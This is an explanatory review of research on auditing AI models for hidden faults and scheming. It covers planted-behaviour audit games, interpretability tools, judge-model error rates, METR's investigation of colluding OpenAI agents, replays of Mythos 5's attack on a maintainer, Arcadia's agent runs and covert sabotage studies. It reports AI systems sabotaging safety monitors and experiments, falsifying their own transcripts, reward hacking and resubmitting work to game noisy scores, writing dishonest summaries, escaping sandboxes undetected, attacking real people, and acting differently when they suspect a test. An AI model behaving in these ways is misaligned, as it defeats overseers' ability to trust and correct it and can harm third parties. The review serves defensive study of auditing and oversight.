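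Scaffolding fixes the first cause fairly well but does little for the other two. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, which is plausible, since more capable agents will probably think of better hypotheses. Until then, how well a tool performs on its own is a poor guide to whether an audit will succeed.

### Models that describe their own faults

One way to avoid relying on the agent's ingenuity is to have the target describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known planted behaviour. They trained a single small set of extra weights that, when attached to any of these models, would make it describe its own behaviour. They then attached the weights to models that had not been used in the training.

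On the original AuditBench models, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained some of the models to fix a bug, and their best tool now scores 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the add-on is still ahead.

The more informative results came from models that other teams had built to be difficult to audit. The Llama replica of the hidden-objective model admitted to 16 of its 52 reward-model quirks with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, it never said that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would have had a list of quirks but would still have had to work out the goal behind them.

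Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on two models from a UK AI Security Institute auditing game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. None of the ten detection methods tried in that game had reliably identified the sandbaggers. With the add-on attached, the two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. A single confession is therefore very weak evidence, but the difference in rates is a useful signal if an auditor can compare against models that don't sandbag.

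These false alarms are the method's main weakness. The add-on tends to make a model claim some of the behaviours the add-on was trained on, even when the model has none of them. It also works less well on faults the model had before the add-on was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, models described the fault in 22% and 26% of answers when they acquired it after that training, but in 8% and 10% when they already had it. A developer auditing a new frontier model would be in the latter position, because any scheming would already be in the model from which the developer had to build the hundreds of training examples.

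### A stronger investigator returns to the 2025 game

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited the original hidden-objective model again, using a more capable agent and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, since the text must then have preserved much of the activation's information.

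This training doesn't require the text to be true, and the tool sometimes produces false claims. For example, if a passage mentions a royal dynasty, its output may state that the passage names a particular king. But the general theme is usually right, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

The experiment also settled a doubt about the 2025 results. Sparse autoencoders had helped the agent only if their training data included the fake documents about reward models, so they may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text without the documents, and only the natural language autoencoders reliably helped. Agents sometimes found the hidden objective using only this tool and chat. In a typical successful run, the agent got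 the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the reply, and read that this was a case of "known reward model biases".

The auditor fails most of the time, even with the NLA tool. MindStudio's *An NLA-Equipped Auditor Found Hidden Model Motivations 12–15% of the Time*, a software vendor's summary of the research, puts the success rate without the tool at under 3%. These figures can't be compared with the 13% from 2025, because the agent, its set-up and the grading all changed. They suggest that this game is still hard, even with a better investigator.

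Agents could even do worse when they had more training data to search. Those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, did better than those that could also search data from later stages of training. The agents with access to the later data assumed that a fault like this must have come from those stages, so they searched there. The agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Like the 2025 agent, the agents in this newer model fixated on an early hypothesis.

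Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper on the game. A model trained on that paper would have the answer in advance, like a human auditor who has already played. The most capable investigators are generally the newest, which are also the most likely to have been trained on published games, so researchers will need a supply of new games with unpublished answers.

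### Interpretability in real audits

Natural language autoencoders have also helped with faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. This behaviour was already obvious, but the tool helped explain it. Its output suggested that the model had become convinced the user's first language was Russian, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples. Someone had translated the prompts in these examples into English but left the replies in the original language.

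Researchers can also use the tool to detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, which bears more directly on scheming. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random points from each of Opus 4.6's replies and checked whether the tool's text at any of them mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, this happened in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. In transcripts of real coding work the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

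The measure is useful only for comparisons. In one test, the model voiced its suspicion more often than the tool detected it, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a long reply.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of misbehaviour and monitoring models' activations. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Auditors who rely on what a model writes will therefore see less of its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and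 deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose an investigator agent examines a new model and finds nothing wrong. How much safer should the developer feel? If *p* is the probability of a hidden fault before the audit, *d* is the chance that the audit would find such a fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then the probability of a fault after a failed search is

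p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A developer might start with a 10% probability that its model is scheming. If the audit would detect a scheming model 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 4.5%. At a detection rate of 22%, the average success rate of agents on AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to 8%. Nobody can rule out a detection rate of 5% for real schemers, in which case the developer would learn almost nothing, because the probability would fall only to 9.5%.

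Changing the tools or the investigator should help more than repeating the same audit, because an agent can find some faults reliably and others almost never. In AuditBench, the agent working with chat alone found the animal-welfare fault in nearly every run, but found the scepticism about regulation in only one run out of 16. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding each fault, ten runs would miss only about 1% of faults. In the extreme case, an agent would find half of all faults 71% of the time and the other half never. It would also average 35.5%, but would still miss half the faults after a thousand runs.

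Agents also rarely report finding no faults. An agent asked for up to ten candidate faults will probably supply ten, whatever the target model is like. Someone therefore has to test and dismiss the candidates before the search can count as having failed, which takes time. A candidate like "praises Anthropic's researchers" is fairly easy to test, because the auditor can send the same message with and without the affiliation. A candidate like "wants to avoid being retrained" is much harder to dismiss, because the target could behave well in every test the auditor thinks of.

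Developers can at least estimate *d* for faults they know how to plant. They can train several kinds of hidden fault into copies of the new model, mix in some untouched copies, and give them all to the same agent without telling it which is which. Suppose the agent finds eight of ten planted loyalties but only one of ten planted goals that appear only in rare situations. If it then finds nothing in the original model, that is decent evidence against a hidden loyalty but hardly any evidence against such a goal. The planted faults give at best an upper limit on *d* for a schemer that recognises the audit and adapts to it, because none of the copies was trying to avoid detection.

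## Analysing transcripts at scale

One audit can produce thousands of transcripts, and the transcript of a long agent run can be longer than several novels. People can't read all of this, so language models do most of the reading and people check a selection. So far, models have been fairly good at noticing a suspicious transcript but much worse at judging what a collection of transcripts means.

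### From transcripts to an explanation

The analysis usually starts with a judge model labelling every transcript. A model then summarises each transcript and groups similar cases, so fifty examples of the same odd behaviour count as one finding. People choose some cases to read in full. If they think they know why the target misbehaved, they can test the explanation by changing a detail of the scenario and running it again.

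Very large collections of transcripts first need a filter that uses little compute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

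The filter may discard the evidence. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set where Claude also had access. One of the four incidents was in that set, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. The second search found all four known incidents, but this is only modest reassurance. By the formula for clean test results, a scan that catches four out of four could still miss up to 49% of such incidents, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

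### Five models in two hours

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so a hostile model could sabotage its successors. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would detect such a model. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems to sabotage the company's work. They then removed the instruction and the model's private planning from the conversations, and trained three saboteur models on the remaining text.

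Nobody trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. Two of them learned from examples of subtle sabotage, but all three sometimes did something blatant. For example, when the auditing agent asked one to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was solved. Two harmless models completed the line-up:

| Model | Further training | Did the agent's own report or scores expose it? |
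|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge | None | Nothing to expose |
| Constitution model | Documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Nothing to expose |
| Subtle saboteur 1 | Subtle sabotage in coding sessions and answers to questions | No |
| Subtle saboteur 2 | Subtle sabotage in coding sessions, and documents describing the sabotage and a motive for it | No |
| Blatant saboteur | Blatant sabotage in coding sessions | Yes |

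Anthropic's version of Petri tested the models with the same settings as a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. These numbers are probably for each model, since three runs per seed come to 2,100. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours, or 24 minutes per model, to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. He still had some concerns about the harmless models, the worst being that one gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

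The agent would have done much worse alone. Its overall report identified neither of the subtle saboteurs, whose average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models. Yet the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts. This evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other misbehaviour. Bowman recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Scores for bizarre unprompted behaviour were particularly useful, although nobody had designed that category to detect sabotage.

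The game was unusually hard in one respect, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than released Claude models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores would have exposed every saboteur if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. Real audits can often use an earlier release for comparison, so averages may work better there. But averages would have worked in the game because its saboteurs were erratic in general, and a careful saboteur might not be.

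### Why the average hid the sabotage

Suppose a judge model scores 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10, and the average is 2. Now suppose the target commits sabotage in ten of them, and the judge gives each of those a 10. The average rises by

10 × (10 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.04

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the averages of two identical models would typically differ by about 0.05 by chance. Running more tests would reduce this noise, but models also differ by more than 0.04 for reasons unrelated to sabotage. So the average is almost useless here, even though the judge scored every case of sabotage correctly.

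Counting the high scores is better but may not be enough. If a harmless but erratic model has 90 high-scoring transcripts and a saboteur has 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone has to read the transcripts to see that ten of the saboteur's show a different kind of problem. Reading a random 20 of the saboteur's 100 high-scoring transcripts gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of those ten, compared with 9% for a random 20 from all 2,100.

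Auditors should therefore sort the transcripts by each score separately and read from the top. An agent's report should also include the worst transcripts, so that readers see them even if its summary leaves them out. This takes little work, and it would probably have exposed both subtle saboteurs without any improvement to the agent.

Researchers also need to read some low-scoring transcripts to find out what the judge misses. A small sample can reveal frequent misses but can't rule out rare ones. If a person reads 50 low-scoring transcripts and finds no sabotage, up to 7% of the rest could still contain it, which is about 140 out of 2,000.

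Reading only the most extreme transcripts fails when no single transcript is incriminating. A model that sandbags on safety research might make only mistakes that look honest. The right method is then to compare average failure rates, because the evidence is that the model fails more often on safety work than on other work of similar difficulty. If it fails 30% of safety tasks and 20% of the others, researchers would need about 290 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this kind of investigation well.

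### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what had happened. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research.

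They spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. The analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. For each transcript section, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers mostly read passages that the agents had selected.

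METR could not test its explanations by rerunning altered scenarios, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved, even from its own researchers. METR's account of why the agents joined the attack therefore relies on what the agents wrote. An analysis agent labelled 97 of 100 agents as interested in learning how the test would score them, but the researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

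One of the most useful checks tested whether the transcripts covered the whole incident. The researchers took random messages and had an agent search for the transcript in which each was written. In the first collection of about 285 transcripts, the agent could find the source of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller collection, in which an agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and another six to their probable author. This is a good task to delegate because a person can easily confirm a match once the agent finds it.

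Other work needed more correction. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

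The most serious omission was that a general search for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search for this specific behaviour found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed an agent that METR knew had done it. The changes METR found were small and obvious tests. Still, a transcript is reliable evidence only if the agent couldn't alter it, so researchers should keep a separate record that the agent can't reach.

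The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had little time to read the results of several searches. METR concludes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose.

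### How accurate judge models are

METR gives examples of errors but no error rate. Gupta and colleagues and Slater and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with people or with one another, but mostly on behaviour that was fairly common in their tests. Scheming is likely to be rare, and when a behaviour is rare, even a judge that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags.

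Suppose 10 of 2,100 transcripts contain scheming, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 transcripts correctly and about 21 incorrectly, so 70% of its flags are wrong even though it labels 99% of transcripts correctly. METR's search for agents that considered alerting a human had a similar problem, and only three to six of the ten cases it returned were real.

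If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *flagged* is the share of all transcripts that the judge flags, *s* is the share of real cases it catches, and *f* is the share of innocent transcripts it flags. In the example, the judge flags 30 of 2,100 transcripts, or 1.43%. The formula gives (1.43% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is about 0.48%, or ten transcripts.

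When the behaviour is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in *f*. If *f* were really 1.4%, the same 30 flags would imply less than one case of scheming. Measuring a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 innocent transcripts with reliable labels, so it is much easier to read the 30 transcripts that the judge flagged.

Researchers can also make the judge stricter, but it will then miss more. Treutlein and colleagues used two graders to measure sabotage outside the blind game. One flagged any flaw that might be sabotage, including some in responses from the harmless models. The other flagged only clear signs of sabotage that a mistake could not explain. It never flagged a harmless model, but by design it ignored subtle sabotage. The loose grader is better for choosing which transcripts to read, but claims about sabotage are better based on the strict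 one.

Different readings of the same instruction can change a result just as much. METR's main estimate is that at least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. The judge was also bad at distinguishing attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program, so METR combined the two categories in its charts.

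Using more copies of the same judge would not fix a bias such as GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the agents it read about, because every copy would probably share it. A judge from another developer might not have the same bias. Treutlein and colleagues ran their graders on the same model they had used to make the saboteurs, which is convenient but makes shared blind spots more likely.

### Testing an explanation by replay

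In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

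Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests that it thought they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI described the evidence on what the model believed as "a mixed picture". Rereading the transcript was unlikely to settle the question, because a sincerely mistaken model and one making excuses could write the same words.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed the incident with different information. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached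 the internet. In separate runs, they stopped and asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

Strong evidence that the maintainer was real did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. This suggests that it was not attacking only because it thought the maintainer was fictional. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

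So the model's stated view of the maintainer does not explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 was using motivated reasoning, looking for reasons to continue with an approach it had already chosen. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments about whether the maintainer was real and counted how often models used them. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably produce some mistakes in the other direction.

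The replays have weaknesses too. The edited summaries contained contradictions, and in at least one run Mythos 5 noticed this. A direct question may also prompt a model to consider something it ignores during a task, so its answer doesn't show what it was taking into account when it attacked. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and did was clear in only three.

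The replays were also simulations, so a model that said its targets were simulated was now correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised them too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore limits what replays can show, as it does for other behavioural tests.

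Mythos 5 seems to have been pursuing the task it was given, so none of this shows that it was scheming. But the same method could test an explanation that involves scheming. If a model seems to have sabotaged some code to avoid being replaced, researchers could remove every mention of its replacement and see whether the sabotage stops. An agent could prepare hundreds of such variations, though a person should still check that each one changes only what it is supposed to.

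### What written reasoning leaves out

Many of these findings depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In the saboteur audit, one model received an unauthorised request to release another AI model. In its reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might build trust if the situation was a test. It then refused, and a judge that saw only the refusal would have approved.

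In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* called monitoring models' written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. That warning looks justified. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

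The clearest change is that models can work out much more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without visible working. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding to behave well because a situation looks like a test is presumably much easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so a capable schemer might not need to write about it. The maths results don't prove this, but they make the absence of such reasoning from a transcript weaker evidence that a model isn't scheming.

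Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, so long transcripts may remain more revealing than short ones. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often they leave content out unprompted.

Judges that see only a model's actions also make mistakes. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

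Visible reasoning can also mislead a judge. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, models considered the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 gave a reason, it was often that the targets were simulated, which a judge might accept. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

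It would make sense to have one judge score the actions alone and another score the actions with the reasoning, then to read the transcripts where their scores disagree. The first judge should flag an attack that the model's reasoning explains away, and the second should flag a refusal with a hostile motive. Both would miss a scheming model that behaves well in a test and writes nothing about why.

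## Checking the agents' own work

When a research agent finishes a study, it leaves behind code, logs and a report, and someone has to decide whether to believe the report. It can be wrong for four different reasons. The agent may have made an honest mistake. It may have described its work as better or more complete than it was. It may have reward-hacked its way to a high score. Or it may have objected to the research and quietly changed it. A single wrong number could come from any of these, but over a whole study they leave different traces:

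| What went wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Honest error | The report matches the code and logs, but the method doesn't answer the question |
| Overstated result | The report describes tests, numbers or finished work that the code and logs don't contain |
| Reward hacking | The score rises while the work barely changes, and drops on a new test |
| Acting on an objection | The work departs from the instructions in the direction the agent prefers, and stops doing so when the agent has nothing to protect |

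These can overlap. For example, an agent that sabotages an experiment usually also has to overstate the result to hide what it did.

### Honest errors

An agent can program well and still have poor judgement. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) found that it could solve some software tasks that had been too hard for every public model METR had tested. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

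Its successor seems to have similar problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when people used Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise. The model cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

Suppose an agent studying deception counts every false statement by the target model as a lie. It will count honest mistakes as deception, even if its code runs perfectly and its report matches its logs. Running the study again would give the same wrong answer, so only someone who checks what the agent counted as a lie will notice the error.

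### Two runs at Arcadia Impact

Reward hacking was the main problem in two of the three runs that Arcadia Impact described in August 2026. In the third run, agents planted a backdoor and soon had no score left to improve. Arcadia gives four to six Claude agents a task and tells them how it will score their work. Each submission contains a hypothesis and a result, and the agents can see one another's submissions and scores on a leaderboard. A run usually lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

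In one run, the agents had to teach a model made-up bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle. A model that had learned this bundle could fill in the rest of it when given only some of its items. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided the model remained coherent.

The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, wrongly reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. A closer look at the logs showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and begun optimising directly against the held-out score. A third had decided that differences between the top scores were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

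That last tactic works because the leaderboard keeps each agent's best score. If a method's true score is 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a single submission will score 60 on average. The best of ten will average about 67.7, and the best of a hundred about 72.5. A better method with a true score of 65 would usually lose to either of these if its inventor submitted it only once. Scoring the winner once more on new data would remove this advantage, since its expected score would be 60 again.

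According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the cheating did not spoil the concept run as a whole. The second run went much worse. Arcadia asked the agents to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers who used it. Judge models scored the post. The agents discovered that the judges were inconsistent, because the same content had scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

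Arcadia's researchers noticed the resubmitting during the run and tried to stop it. They first asked the agents to try new things. The agents made a slightly larger change to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. The researchers then changed how the score was calculated. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a debate, held practice debates with models of their own, concluded that these scores were noisy too, and again went back to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one of them had written independently. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored badly and dropped it.

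Arcadia attributes this to conflicting instructions, with the agents putting the original one (maximise the score) ahead of the later ones (do good science). This seems right, and it suggests that researchers should stop a run that is going wrong and rewrite the task rather than argue with the agents. Arcadia also suspects that the task encouraged cheating, because it fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side. The agents may have inferred from this that misrepresentation was acceptable.

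### Work that people misread

According to Arcadia, the agents develop incomprehensible language in every run. In the backdoor run, one late title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Such language makes this kind of problem harder to spot, because a researcher who can't understand the submissions has to rely on the score or ask another model to explain them.

Arcadia has the impression that a researcher with an idea of how the run went will ask a model to look for what they already expect to find. As a result, cheating was overlooked in the concept run, and the researcher overlooked good work in a repeat of the blog-post run. The researcher had dismissed the whole repeat, but one agent, after restarting with an empty memory, had stopped resubmitting and begun collecting data from an online forum for alignment research. Other agents had used outside models to test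 their claims properly. When the agent with the forum data later lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

To keep the work understandable, a second agent could try to rebuild the result using only the first agent's written description. If the description is too vague or garbled to follow, the attempt will probably fail, and people will learn of the problem before they rely on the result.

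### Asking an agent what it is doing

Arcadia found both the hidden cheating and the hidden good work through check-ins. Researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and question the copy, so the original continues undisturbed. They ask the copy to state its current goal in its own words and to say whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A judge model then compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and scores the agent from 0 (optimizing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended result).

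The agents were surprisingly frank. The one submitting near-duplicates said it treated each submission as an independent draw because only its best score counted, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

Still, self-report is weak evidence. An agent that wants to hide something can lie, as Arcadia acknowledges. Even a sincere answer may be a poor guide to behaviour, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack showed. Asking about the competition could also lead the agent to agree that the competition distorted its behaviour, because the question hints at that possibility.

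A low check-in score is more useful than a high one because it points researchers to a specific part of the log, where they can compare the agent's admission with what it submitted. A high score is no reason to skip the log, particularly in research on scheming, where a dishonest agent would give the same answers as an honest one.

### How often agents cheat and overclaim

Developers' own tests show large improvements during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses some of the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI hid an easier route to an answer in the equipment that runs the test, where a well-behaved model should know not to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack there in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it nearly always failed without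 cheating. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, puts Sol's rate at 48%, presumably with different effort settings.)

OpenAI also tested whether the models described their work honestly. On coding tasks chosen to tempt them, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for instance by reporting checks it had not made. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did.

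Anthropic's models have improved too. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's reading of the June system card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, covers coding problems with no legitimate solution.

| Behaviour tested | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the planted target in very hard security problems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
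| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Summarising coding work dishonestly | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

The tests differ too much to compare the two companies, and most deliberately tempt the model, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often went along with instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be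 low. A researcher whose instructions make the hoped-for result too obvious could run into this problem.

The improvement may also come partly from the model recognising that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in one environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if the pattern is general, a model that recognises a benchmark could cheat about five times as often in a real study as its test results suggest.

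In Anthropic's own measurements, an investigator using interpretability tools also found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the published rates for this effect.

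### Agents that object to the research

An agent that cheats for a higher score is usually still trying to complete the task, but one that objects to the task may try to make it fail. Models could object to much of the work in scheming research, which involves deceiving target models, training harmful goals into them and changing their values.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated such a conflict, in which a fictional alignment team was about to train away some of a model's capacity for introspection. The research agent had objected that the model would lose its ability to say that it withdrew consent, but the project lead had overruled the objection and restricted where the agent could post.

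Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authority in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of the 20 runs (55%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%), it did so covertly, changing the experiment while presenting it as legitimate. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, the training had no effect, but Gemini reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary left out any changes.

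Kimi K2.6 made one covert intervention, an undisclosed backup. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, but with only 20 runs each, any one of them could have a true rate of covert intervention of up to 16%. These ten intervened openly in about a third of their runs, for example by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team. Open intervention can delay a project but doesn't lead anyone to a false conclusion.

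Lynch and colleagues searched for failures like this by inventing scenarios, simulating them with Petri and repeatedly revising them, in this case mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 55% therefore isn't an estimate of how often Gemini would sabotage ordinary research, and the results can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior. The study does show that, at least in simulation, a widely used model sometimes sabotages safety research it disagrees with, without any instruction to do so.

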